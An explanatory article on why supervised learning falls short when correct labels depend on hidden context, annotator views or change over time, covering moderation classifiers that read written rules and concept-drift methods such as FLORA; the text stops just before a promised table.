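# Limits of supervised learning when right answers depend on context or change over time

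## What supervised learning assumes about the right answer

Supervised learning trains a computer model on examples, each of which pairs an input with an output that somebody has recorded as correct. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the recorded ones as closely as possible. Engineers have used the method for decades to read handwriting, recognise speech and assess credit risk. The language models behind today's chatbots also depend on it, first when they learn to continue text and again when they learn to answer questions.

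Supervised learning trains a model on a fixed set of examples, but the right answer to a question can depend on who is asking or change from one year to the next. For some tasks, nobody could have written down the right answer in the first place. Developers address these problems partly by adding human feedback, meaning people's reactions to a model's outputs, and partly by methods that involve no feedback, such as giving the model more information with each question. Which remedy fits depends on why the examples fell short, and that depends on what supervised learning assumes.

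### Inputs, labels and loss

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021), a machine learning textbook, gives the example of predicting the sex of an abalone, a marine snail, from the number of rings on its shell. The ring count is the input, $x$, and the sex is the label, $y$, which is the output the model should give. A dataset is a list of $n$ such pairs, and a model is a function $f$ that takes an input and returns a prediction, $f(x)$.

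Training also needs a number for how wrong a prediction is, and a loss function supplies it. For a choice between categories the simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. For a numerical prediction a common choice is the square of the difference between prediction and label. Training then means searching some family of functions for the one with the lowest average loss over the dataset:

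$$\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{loss}(f(x_i),\,y_i)$$

In a neural network, the family consists of every possible setting of the network's weights. Training adjusts those weights slightly, a few examples at a time, in the direction that lowers the loss.

A model that predicts the sex of snails is useful for snails whose sex isn't already recorded, so the aim is a low loss on new snails. Hardt and Recht call the difference between the loss on new cases and the loss on the training examples the generalization gap. Much of learning theory is about keeping that gap small, but most of the difficulties discussed here would remain even if it were zero.

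### What a perfect learner ends up with

Even with unlimited data, the best possible function for predicting an abalone's sex from its ring count would misjudge many abalone, because snails with the same number of rings can be of either sex. In the textbook's figures, which Hardt and Recht simplified for teaching, males are the majority among snails with up to eight rings and females are the majority from nine rings upward. The rule with the fewest errors is therefore to guess "male" up to eight rings and "female" after that. This rule is still often wrong, because the two sexes are nearly equally common at most ring counts.

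Most modern classifiers, including language models, give a probability for each possible label. Developers train them with log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded label, so a confident wrong prediction produces a large loss. Suppose 60 of every 100 seven-ring snails are male. A model that gives "male" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of about 0.98 (using natural logarithms), compared with 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.67 at 0.6, which is the lowest average loss possible for these snails.

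Younes (2024), in *Introduction to Machine Learning*, proves the general result. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the true probability of each label given the input, and let $\pi(y)$ be the probabilities that the model gives. The model's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by

$$\sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{P(y \mid x)}{\pi(y)} \;\ge\; 0$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. So a perfect learner with unlimited data learns only $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input.

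A 60/40 split in the labels can arise because the input leaves the answer open, because the people who recorded the labels sometimes made mistakes, or because they disagreed with one another. These situations call for different responses, but the model's output is the same 60/40 in all of them. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, describe labels as the product of a fixed function, sometimes with random noise added, as when the labels come from "a human judge who makes occasional errors". This description assumes that there is one true answer behind the noise, and the training objective does not test that assumption.

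Squared loss discards even more. Younes shows that the best prediction under it is the average label for the given input. If half a household wants the thermostat at 18 degrees and the other half wants it at 24, the ideal model predicts 21, which neither half wants.

Younes also splits a model's expected squared error into three parts. The first arises because the chosen family of functions may not contain the best predictor, and a larger family reduces it. The second arises because the dataset is finite, and more data reduces it. The third is the Bayes error, which is the error of the best possible function of $x$. It depends only on how inputs and labels occur together, so neither a larger model nor more examples can lower it, but changing what goes into $x$ can. Hardt and Recht note, for example, that one could measure the length of the shell as well as the rings, and repeat the counting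 over both.

### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

It may not be obvious that a chatbot has much in common with a snail classifier. Language models start with pretraining, in which developers train a network on a very large body of text to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The input is all the text so far and the label is the token that actually came next. No person has to write the labels, which is why researchers often call this self-supervised learning, but the loss is the same log loss, averaged over the positions in a text:

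$$-\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i=1}^{|x|}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the whole sequence of tokens, $|x|$ is its length, and $x_{<i}$ is the tokens before position $i$. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes next-token prediction as the fundamental training objective of modern language models and the basis of much of their later training.

An ideal pretrained model would therefore predict how likely each next token is, given the text so far, in the kind of documents its developers collected. Such a model would not necessarily answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a pretrained model might continue by asking for the capital of Germany and then of Italy. This is not a mistake under the training objective, because one question often follows another on a quiz sheet.

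Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes a pretrained model's behaviour by continuing its training on prompts paired with written answers, which serve as labels. The model learns, for example, to reply that the capital of France is Paris. Lambert calls the procedure "supervised learning at its core". SFT keeps the loss function from pretraining, but developers usually mask the prompt so that only the answer's tokens count towards the loss and the model does not practise predicting what users will ask. The datasets are small compared with those used in pretraining. Lambert puts the number at roughly 10,000 examples, mostly written by people, for the recipe behind InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later chatbots. For the open Tülu 3 models of 2024, Lambert gives a figure of about a million, mostly generated by other models.

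### Four assumptions

For a low loss on the dataset to mean right answers in use, four things have to hold.

Supervised learning assumes that the recorded input is enough to determine the right answer. The right answer to "How do I get to the station?" depends on where the person asking is. A model that receives only the question can learn $P(y \mid x)$ perfectly and still be of little use, because the probability is spread over directions from every street in town. The person's location is hidden context, which is information that affects which answer is right but is not part of the input.

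Supervised learning can handle answers that vary with context, provided that the context is in the input. The English word "bank" becomes *banque* in French if it holds money and *rive* if it borders a river. A model trained on single words can learn only how often each translation occurs, but one trained on whole sentences also has the neighbouring words in $x$, and a word such as "river" or "loan" usually shows which translation is right. Two sentences that share a word are different inputs, so the training objective allows the word to be translated differently in each. Developers also add context to the input when they use a system prompt, a block of text placed before the user's message, to supply the date and time, which Lambert mentions as a standard use.

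The relation between input and answer also has to stay the same. A model that learned the price of a stamp last year will keep giving that price after the post office raises it. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) describes the usual theory, in which inputs come from one "fixed but unknown" distribution and labels from another. Hardt and Recht acknowledge that populations can change over time and may depend on a particular social context or place, but they set the issue aside, as they say learning theory commonly does. When the right output for a given input changes, which researchers call concept drift, the model is left with a $P(y \mid x)$ that is no longer correct.

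Supervised learning also assumes that the inputs a model meets later do not depend on its own outputs. A learner driver who has only watched an expert stay in the middle of the lane has not seen how to steer back from the edge, where a single steering mistake can lead. In the theory that Barto and Dietterich describe, training inputs and later inputs come from the same distribution, and the goal is a low expected loss under that distribution, so errors count more on common inputs and not at all on inputs that never occur. Their example is a program that reads the standard printable characters of English text. Its training images include no Greek or Hebrew letters, which does no harm as long as nobody shows it any. When a model drives or holds a conversation, however, its own mistake can produce an unfamiliar input, which makes further mistakes more likely. This effect is known as compounding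 error.

Textbooks usually combine the stability of the relation and the independence of later inputs into a single assumption, that all examples are drawn independently from the same distribution ("i.i.d.").

Finally, supervised learning assumes that someone can supply the right output beforehand. Few people could write the ideal wedding speech, though most guests can tell whether the one they heard was good. Barto and Dietterich distinguish between tasks in much this way. People read handwriting easily but cannot explain how, so they can provide examples but not a program. Few people, if any, can play master-level chess or run a national power grid efficiently, but people can score an attempt. Without a $y$ in the dataset, the training objective has nothing to compare $f(x)$ with.

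### Labels and feedback

The wedding guests also supply information, but of a different kind from a label. A label exists before the model acts and stays the same whatever the model does. Lecture slides from Marmara University, *Evaluative Feedback Week #2*, distinguish instructive from evaluative signals: the instructive signal in supervised learning indicates the correct action regardless of the action taken, while an evaluative signal depends entirely on the action taken.

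Barto and Dietterich illustrate evaluation with a person walking around to find a mobile phone signal. The phone's indicator shows how good reception is at the current spot, but not where it is best or even which way to walk. In a supervised version of the task, somebody would tell the person where reception is best in a number of example places. Without that help, the person has to try different spots, including some bad ones, and compare them, because a single reading can't show whether one spot is better than another.

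Human feedback is a person's reaction to a model's output, and it comes in several forms. A rating gives a single output a value, such as a thumbs up or down, or a number. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), for example, uses a scale from 1 to 10. A comparison records which of two outputs a person prefers, or that the person finds them equal. Researchers favour comparisons partly because they assume people find relative judgements easier than absolute scores. Lambert adds that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. However, the preferred answer may still be wrong, since the person only judged it better than one alternative. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually uses comparisons to train a model to produce outputs that score well by people's recorded preferences.

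Feedback in words can explain why someone is dissatisfied with a response, which a low score can't. Fernandes and colleagues (2023) give the example "Misses the ethical concerns" in *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of feedback on generated text. However, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), people take about three times as long to give feedback in words as to state a preference, and using such comments in training is not straightforward. People also give some of this feedback without being asked. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) examines ordinary conversations for the parts of a user's message that refer back to the model's last response, such as "That's incorrect" or a sentence that starts "No, I wanted".

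Definitions of feedback vary. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 141 papers, includes unintentional signals such as facial expressions, as well as demonstrations, in which an expert performs the task for the model to imitate. But a demonstration is closer to a label in one respect, because an expert can record it before any model has done anything. Corrections resemble both feedback and labels. A person who rewrites a model's faulty answer is responding to the model's output, but the result is an input paired with a right output, which developers can add to the dataset and train on with the same loss as before.

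## When the right answer depends on information missing from the input

Online platforms train classifiers to decide which messages to remove, and the right decision often depends on where a message appears. Suppose one company moderates a gaming forum and a school's message board. The forum allows the sentence "I'm going to find you and kill you", because players say it about the next round, but the school bans it. The company trains a single classifier on its moderators' past decisions, but each example contains only the message and the verdict. For this sentence, 70% of the verdicts are "allowed", all from the forum, and 30% are "banned", all from the school.

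### How training averages over hidden context

Let $z$ stand for the hidden context, which here is the site. The right answer is then $y(x, z)$, but the model receives only $x$, and the most it can learn from any number of examples is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, z)$$

This is an average of the right answers in each context, weighted by how often each context occurs with that input. For the threatening sentence, the average is 0.7 for "allowed" and 0.3 for "banned".

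The loss function determines what the ideal model outputs for this mixture. For the squared loss, the table codes "allowed" as 0 and "banned" as 1.

| Loss function | Best output without the site's name | Lowest average loss without the name | Lowest average loss with the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 loss | the majority answer, "allowed" | 0.30 | 0 |
| Log loss | the mixture, 70% "allowed" and 30% "banned" | 0.88 bits | 0 |
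| Squared loss | the mean, 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

The figure for log loss is the entropy of the mixture, here with logarithms to base 2 so that the unit is the bit:

$$-0.7\log_2 0.7 - 0.3\log_2 0.3 \approx 0.88$$

A classifier that always answers "allowed" makes the fewest errors, but its overall accuracy of 70% does not show that it is always right on the forum and always wrong at the school. A language model that draws its answer at random from the mixture is right less often, with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. It errs in 42% of cases, and its errors occur on both sites.

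More data only makes the estimate of the mixture more precise. The standard error of the estimated 30% share falls from about 4.6 percentage points with 100 labelled copies of the sentence to about 0.46 points with 10,000. But even with 10,000 copies, the classifier can't distinguish the school cases from the others.

Adding the site's name to the input removes the problem, because each combination of sentence and site has only one right verdict. For this sentence, the name reduces the lowest possible log loss from 0.88 bits to zero. In general the reduction is $H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, Z)$, the entropy of the answer given the input minus its entropy given both input and context. A developer can estimate it by training one model with the extra field and one without, then comparing their losses on examples neither has seen.

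Messages often contain clues to their context. A threat that includes the word "respawn" probably comes from the forum, so $P(z \mid x)$ is no longer 70/30 and the model makes fewer mistakes. But if a pupil used gaming language to threaten a classmate, the model would label the threat as if it came from the forum.

The average also depends on the mix of contexts in the data. If the company signs up enough schools that 60% of the verdicts on the sentence are "banned", the classifier will start to remove the sentence from the gaming forum, even though the forum's rules haven't changed. Widmer and Kubat, who studied concept drift in the 1990s, traced changes in the right answer to this kind of shift in hidden context.

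Differences in rules account for a good deal of the apparent disagreement in real safety data. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) used ten public test sets of requests to AI assistants and the assistants' responses, each labelled under its makers' own definition of harm. They had two language models check every label against the rules of Reflection, the company that built Iris. According to both models, the original label conflicted with those rules for 16% of the 5,582 requests and 16% of the 7,650 responses. In nearly nine in ten of these conflicts, the item had originally been labelled harmful. Some of the conflicts may be mistakes by the checking models, but anyone who pools such datasets without recording whose definition each label follows creates the problem of the forum and the school on a larger scale.

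### Annotators as hidden context

A label can also depend on who supplied it, which the input doesn't show. Developers often ask several annotators to label each item and then keep only the majority label, which discards the record of who disagreed. This matters if the dissenters held a different view rather than made mistakes.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate the two with methods from survey research. Survey researchers have long distinguished a person's true value from the answer that the person gives. Someone who watches three hours of television a day might report two hours in one interview and four in the next. Chew and colleagues apply the same idea to labels, starting with the assumption that each item has one true label. On an underlying numerical scale, annotator $i$'s response to item $j$ on occasion $t$ is

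$$Y^{*}_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the item's true value and $\beta_j$ is the effect of its difficulty. A sentence such as "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" is hard for everyone, because "that can talk" could describe either the bird or the cage. The term $\rho_i$ covers lasting tendencies of the annotator, such as carelessness or a lack of medical knowledge, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ covers passing influences such as tiredness. Another function converts the total into the probability that the annotator gives the correct label.

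To allow for real differences of view, Chew and colleagues replace the shared truth $\mu_j$ with a separate truth for each annotator:

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

The new term, $\delta_{ij}$, is the stable difference between how annotator $i$ interprets item $j$ and how people in general interpret it. Suppose one annotator always labels "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does. If each item has a single true label, at least one of them is wrong. Both can be right if the true label can differ between annotators, and an annotator then errs only by giving a label that does not match their own view.

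A single round of labels can't show which account is correct, so Chew and colleagues turned to a dataset with two rounds. In the first, four annotators each labelled 500 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their choices. Two months later, the same people judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. An annotator who rejects their own earlier label probably made a mistake in the first round, while one who accepts it probably holds a different view from the others.

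Whether errors varied more between items or between annotators depended on how Chew and colleagues defined an error. When they counted every departure from the consensus, error rates varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale) than between annotators (0.30). When they counted only the labels that annotators later rejected themselves, error rates hardly varied between items (0.05) but varied widely between annotators (1.19). A typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own labels. Annotators were less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items, even though they departed from the consensus most often on those items. The higher rate of departures partly follows from the method, since Chew and colleagues used the annotations themselves to identify ambiguous items.

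They also proposed a test of whether there is one truth or several, based on who accepts whose labels. If there is one truth, acceptance should vary mainly from item to item, but if there are several, it should depend much more on who wrote the label and on which pairs of people see things the same way. Annotators accepted about 90% of labels. The variance was 0.94 between items, 1.16 between judges, 0.23 between pairs and 0.02 between label writers.

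Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better, but these figures are less conclusive. The variances for writers and pairs are well below the variance for items, the opposite of the pattern they set out for individual truths. The large variance between judges could simply mean that some of the four were stricter than others. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two people may also agree consistently because they use the same shortcut or learned from the same guidelines, and they treat their result as evidence for differences of view but don't claim it is proof.

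*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that annotators differ in stable ways. The researchers used the same 500 pairs and a second dataset, in which four other annotators scored how closely two sentences matched in meaning. On the first dataset, they trained a classifier to recognise the annotator from a label and its explanation. It was right 57% of the time with one annotation and 96% of the time with an average over 50 annotations by the same person, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of this accuracy reflects writing style, since one annotator wrote longer explanations than the rest and another used more words like "might".

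Chen and colleagues then tested whether a language model could predict which label a particular annotator would choose. Given a written profile of the annotator and 50 examples of their work, a small model, Qwen3-4B, matched the annotator's label 54.5% of the time. Separate copies, each fine-tuned on one annotator's work, reached 63.8%. The figures for Llama-3.2-3B were 41.2% and 51.2%. Some of the gain may come from learning the task itself, because the prompted models had no training on it, and much larger prompted models narrowed the gap. Chen and colleagues also trained one shared model on everyone's annotations, identifying the annotator only by an ID in the input. This model was much worse at telling the annotators apart. Recording the context is therefore not always enough, because an ID doesn't describe the annotator and the model still has to learn how that person labels.

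### Disagreement as noise and as information

Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, describe two ways to treat label variation. The traditional one assumes that each item has a single true label and that disagreement is error, which developers should correct or average away. This is reasonable when the assumption holds. If five annotators each mislabel photographs of cats and dogs 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong only about 6% of the time, and larger panels are wrong even less often.

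When people hold different views, labeling by majority vote discards the minority's view. Suppose 30% of a population finds a certain joke offensive. A majority of five randomly chosen annotators will call it inoffensive about 84% of the time, and a majority of several hundred will almost always do so. Adding annotators makes the label more consistent by making the minority's view less likely to determine it.

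Researchers who see disagreement among annotators as information keep more than the most common answer. A soft label records a proportion for each answer, such as 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for three categories. Gruber and colleagues also discuss labels that are distributions over such proportions. Such a label can express both a best estimate of 70% and how uncertain that estimate is. This is useful because 7 annotators out of 10 are weaker evidence than 700 out of 1,000.

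With log loss, training on a soft label has the same effect as training on each annotator's answer separately, because the average loss is the same. The ideal model is again the mixture $P(y \mid x)$. Soft labels therefore preserve what share of annotators objected to the joke, but not which ones. To predict how a particular person or group would react, a developer needs a dataset that keeps each annotator's labels separate and a model that receives some information about the annotator.

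Majority labels can also make a model look better than it is. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) used people's answers to five questions about 300 posts that TikTok had removed, all concerning a German state election. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.81 on whether a post was political, 0.48 on whether it was intolerant and 0.38 on whether it encouraged reflection. The largest models in two families, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 VL, did very well on the political question. On intolerance, Ruiz and colleagues compared the models' answers over five runs with the proportion of people who had said yes. The medium-sized models came closer than the largest ones, with mean squared errors of 0.17 against 0.31 for Gemma and 0.12 against 0.20 for Qwen. The study shows that a model's high score on questions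 with an agreed answer is weak evidence of how well it will do on the others. It doesn't show that larger models are generally worse at matching the proportion of people who say yes, because the largest Qwen model was the best of its family on the two questions about entertainment.

It is hard to decide which view applies to a given task. Gruber and colleagues point out that people reason in a circle, taking disagreement as a sign that a task is subjective and then using its subjectivity to explain the disagreement. They argue that label variation usually contains both error and real differences of view. The second round of judgments in the data that Chew and colleagues used helps to partly separate the two, because it lets annotators identify their own mistakes. Even with a perfect separation, a platform would still have to remove the joke or leave it up, and no training method can determine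 whose view should prevail. Platforms usually settle such questions in written rules.

### Classifiers that read the rules

Adding the site's name to the input brings the error to zero in the example because the dataset contains verdicts from both sites. If the company took on a third site, such as a forum for crime novelists, the classifier couldn't make use of its name until moderators had labelled messages from that site. Adding the site's written rules to the input is more useful, since a model that can interpret text may be able to apply rules that were not in its training data.

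In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, two open-weight safety models that take a written set of rules as input along with the content to be classified. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts them with traditional classifiers, which developers train on thousands of examples that people have labelled according to a set of rules. A traditional classifier isn't given the rules, so it has to infer them from what the labelled items have in common, and developers have to retrain it when the rules change. The new models reason in writing about how the rules apply before giving a verdict, and developers can change the rules by editing the text.

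OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends rules that define their terms, list what is and isn't a violation, and give short examples of borderline cases. It advises against words like "generally" and "usually", and recommends stating which rule takes precedence when two conflict. Early testing suggested that 400 to 600 tokens was the best length for the rules, although the models could handle about 10,000. The rules therefore include some labelled examples, but far fewer than a training set does.

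*Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which OpenAI gave the models several sets of rules at once and counted an answer as correct only if the verdict was right under every set. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. The general-purpose models OpenAI built them from scored about 32%, and GPT-5, a much larger model, scored 43.2%. OpenAI's internal version scored 52.2%.

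The differences were smaller on two public datasets. These results use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that break the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breaking items that the model flags). On a moderation dataset from 2022, both safeguard models scored 82.9% and GPT-5 scored 79.8%. On ToxicChat, a set of messages to a chatbot, the safeguard models scored just under 80% and GPT-5 scored 81.0%.

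OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks. The safeguard models are also slow and expensive to run on every message. OpenAI itself uses small classifiers to select the content that needs closer examination, and runs the reasoning model only on that content.

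A model given rules in its input may not learn to use them. If every threat in the training data comes with rules that ban threats, the model can achieve a low loss from the message alone. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small model for labelling content, describes a way to prevent this by training on identical content with different labels under different rules. The threatening sentence would appear once with the forum's rules and the label "allowed", and once with the school's rules and the label "banned", so a model that ignores the rules would get one of the two wrong.

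This works only if the rules are clear. *CoPE* therefore used another language model to reword each set of rules without changing its meaning, and compared the labels that an AI labelling system gave under the two versions. Where the labels differed, the developers looked for the ambiguous wording and fixed it.

### Tests of rule-reading models in 2026

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-safeguard on harder sets of rules. The benchmark contains 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, each with three sets of rules, and the model has to list every rule the conversation breaks. The first set has about 16 rules that apply separately. The second has about 29, including exceptions that cancel other rules and conditions that make them stricter. The third has 33 on average and states them using invented concepts, so that a model can't rely on what it has already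 learned about safety. The table gives the percentage of conversations for which a model listed exactly the right rules.

| Model and method | Separate rules | Interacting rules | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, all rules at once | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.5, all rules at once | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
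| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |

An exact match is a strict standard, since a conversation breaks about six rules on average and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Even so, the drop from 38.6% to 2.0% shows that gpt-oss-safeguard couldn't work out how the rules affected one another. It did far better when Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time and supplied the other rules that affected it. Much of its difficulty therefore lay in combining rules, and a developer can reduce that difficulty by dividing up the task, though this requires running the model many more times. The invented concepts remained hard for both models. Language models generated the conversations, the rules and the correct answers, and human experts agreed with the answers in over 90% of the cases they reviewed.

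Ovalle and colleagues instead trained Iris Content Guard, a classifier that takes no rules as input, on about 60,000 labelled records and another 107,000 that a larger model had scored. On Reflection's own benchmark, its F1 score was 88.8% for requests and 89.0% for responses. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model, which received Reflection's rules in its prompt, scored 74.7% and 64.7% while using about three times as much computation.

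This fits OpenAI's statement about classifiers with plenty of labels, but the comparison favours Iris because Reflection trained it on labels that follow the same rules as the benchmark. Language models also supplied many of the labels in both the training data and the benchmark. On the public request sets with their original labels, Iris still led by 0.82 to 0.69. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model with the rules in its input, came within 0.3 points of Iris on Reflection's requests, but it trailed by almost nine points on responses and needed about five times as much computation. A trained classifier can do without the rules in its input here because the same rules apply to every item, at least until Reflection changes them.

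A platform can also show a model its past decisions instead of its rules. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compared rules with past decisions on posts from the social network Bluesky, which they labelled themselves. On 1,000 posts similar to ones Bluesky had already moderated, Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 0.83 with the full rules and 0.84 with typical past decisions. On 1,000 random posts, it scored 0.60 and 0.59, while Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22. Only 27 of the random posts broke the rules, so a few posts could change those scores considerably. Using past decisions made Gemini almost three times as expensive to run, which favours written rules when a platform has them.

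Majumdar and colleagues also found evidence for the concern behind CoPE's training method. Meta trained Llama Guard 4 to apply a fixed list of harms. On the posts similar to moderated ones, replacing that list with Bluesky's rules raised its F1 score only from 0.53 to 0.58. Llama 4, the general-purpose model used for comparison, scored 0.76 with the same rules. Training a model under one fixed set of rules seems to make it less able to follow another.

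Written rules do not end disagreement either. When two models reached different verdicts on the same post, they tended to cite different rules. For example, one labelled a crude insult to Christ as intolerance, while the other labelled it as rudeness. Two of the researchers independently judged which model had made the better decision in each such case, and they agreed only slightly more often than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement).

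Majumdar and colleagues also treated each post on its own, which left out other relevant information. Whether a reply is rude may depend on the conversation before it, and some posts link to harmful material elsewhere. A model given every rule could therefore still lack the facts needed to apply them.

### When to record the context and when to ask for feedback

If a developer knows which context matters and can obtain it, the first remedy is to record it and include it in the input. For the company with two sites, this means adding one field to each example. Asking people to rate the classifier's outputs would get the same information more slowly and at greater expense, and would fail in the same way if nobody recorded which site each rating came from. Preferences between two outputs also depend on hidden context.

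Recording all the relevant context is rarely possible or desirable. Each new field divides the data into smaller groups, leaving fewer examples in each from which to learn the right answer. Some context is also private. Chen and colleagues warn that a person's past annotations may reveal sensitive patterns, such as political or cultural ones, and say that developers should model individuals only with their consent.

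Feedback is more useful when nobody knows which context matters. Suppose the company has never thought of the two sites as different. Once the classifier is running, all the complaints about threats it left up come from the school, and a moderator who looks through them will notice the pattern. The company then knows which field to add to the input and can retrain the classifier with ordinary supervised learning.

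Feedback also helps when only the user knows the context and hasn't mentioned it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a dinner recipe may not think to say they are vegetarian until the chatbot suggests a beef stew. Their reply, "I don't eat meat", supplies the missing part of the input. The chatbot could have asked first, but it would have had to pick a useful question from many possible ones.

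## When the right answer changes over time

Suppose the gaming forum from the previous section decides to ban threats, even joking ones. From that day, the right verdict there on "I'm going to find you and kill you" changes, but every forum example in the training data has the old one. The site's name no longer helps, because it is the same before and after the change. The company could add the date to the input, but no record made before the decision contains the new verdict.

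### Changes in the answers and changes in the inputs

The distribution of the data at time $t$ is the product of two factors:

$$P_t(x, y) = P_t(x)\,P_t(y \mid x)$$

$P_t(x)$ is how often each input arrives. Concept drift is a change in the other factor, $P_t(y \mid x)$.

Suppose a model estimates postage from a photograph of a parcel. If customers start to send larger parcels, $P_t(x)$ changes. The old examples are still correct, but few of them show large parcels, so the model may do badly on these until the developer adds more. If the post office raises its prices, $P_t(y \mid x)$ changes. The parcels look the same as before, but the old examples are now wrong. The developer can detect the trend towards larger parcels from the photographs alone, but needs new prices to detect the price rise. The developer also needs to know which change has happened, because the old examples are worth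 keeping in the first case and harmful in the second. Many studies call both changes "concept drift".

### Drift as hidden context

Concept drift is often caused by hidden context that changes over time, as Widmer and Kubat argued in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (1996). For example, the rules for predicting the weather differ between summer and winter, so if a program's input doesn't include the season, its rules will stop working every few months. Adding the season would remove this drift.

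Their method, FLORA, processes one example at a time and learns simple rules such as "colour is white and temperature is low". It works as follows:

1. The program predicts the class of the next example and then receives the right answer.
2. It adds the example to a window of recent examples and revises its rules to fit the window. Rules that match only positive examples form its current description of the concept. Rules that match both positive and negative examples stay in reserve, because they may become useful again once the contradicting examples have left the window.
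3. It looks for signs of drift. One sign is recent accuracy that is below 70% and falling. Another is a set of rules that has become long relative to the number of examples it covers. If either appears, the program discards the oldest 20% of the window. If the rules seem stable, it keeps the window at the same size or shrinks it slightly, and otherwise it lets the window grow.
4. A later version, FLORA3, also stores its rules whenever they are stable. When it suspects drift, it looks for a stored set that suits the current window, refits that set to the examples there, and adopts it if it is more concise than the current rules.

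Widmer and Kubat tested the programs on blocks that varied in size, colour and shape. The concept to learn changed every 40 examples, from "small and red" to "green or circular" to "medium or large". Accuracy fell sharply at each change and soon climbed back towards 100%. When the three concepts returned, FLORA3 usually recovered faster than the version without a memory. FLORA3 did worse the first time the third concept appeared, and Widmer and Kubat point out that it sometimes brings back an old concept by mistake.

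A wrong prediction can also mean that somebody mislabelled the example. In the early versions of FLORA, one mislabelled example was enough to remove a good rule from the current description. FLORA4 therefore keeps a rule for as long as its accuracy is reliably higher than the frequency of the class it predicts. This makes the program more robust to labelling errors, but no setting avoids the trade-off between reacting quickly to drift and ignoring noise.

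More recent data also seem to pass through distinct phases. In *Latent States in Neural Networks*, Guan (2026) trained separate classifiers on 35 two-month periods of Reddit posts and 56 three-month periods of Yelp reviews, then used the classifiers' weights to divide each timeline into phases. Classifiers did better on other periods from their own phase than on equally distant periods from another phase, though the effect was weaker for Yelp. The phases partly reflected how common each label was, but the advantage remained after Guan controlled for this. Guan's method assumes phases never return, so the study can't show whether FLORA3's stored rules would have helped.

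### How much drift a learner can follow

No method can follow every kind of drift. If the right answer to every question switches at random between "yes" and "no" after each example, past examples contain no information about the next one. Theorists therefore ask how much drift a learner can tolerate if its error has to stay below some level. Widmer and Kubat report a result by Helmbold and Long, who described a learner that succeeds as long as

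$$\Delta \le \frac{c\,\varepsilon^2}{d\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable probability of getting the next example wrong. The drift, $\Delta$, is the probability that the right rules before and after one step disagree about a randomly drawn example. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, $d$, measures how flexible the family of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way, which is 3 for straight lines that divide points on a plane. The constant $c$ doesn't depend on the other quantities.

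*Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) reports that Long later proved a bound without the logarithm, so the tolerable drift is of order $\varepsilon^2/d$. Helmbold and Long also proved that, for some common families of functions, no method can tolerate drift above a similar limit.

A simplified calculation shows where the square comes from. It is only illustrative, since it leaves out the constants and logarithms in the real bounds. Suppose a learner trains on the latest $n$ examples. With a fixed concept, its error would be about $d/n$, which falls as the window grows. With drift, an example from $k$ steps ago has an outdated label with probability of about $k\Delta$. The average example in the window is $n/2$ steps old, so

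$$\text{error} \approx \frac{d}{n} + \frac{n\Delta}{2}$$

The table uses $d = 50$ and $\Delta = 0.0001$, so the right answer changes for one input in 10,000 at each step.

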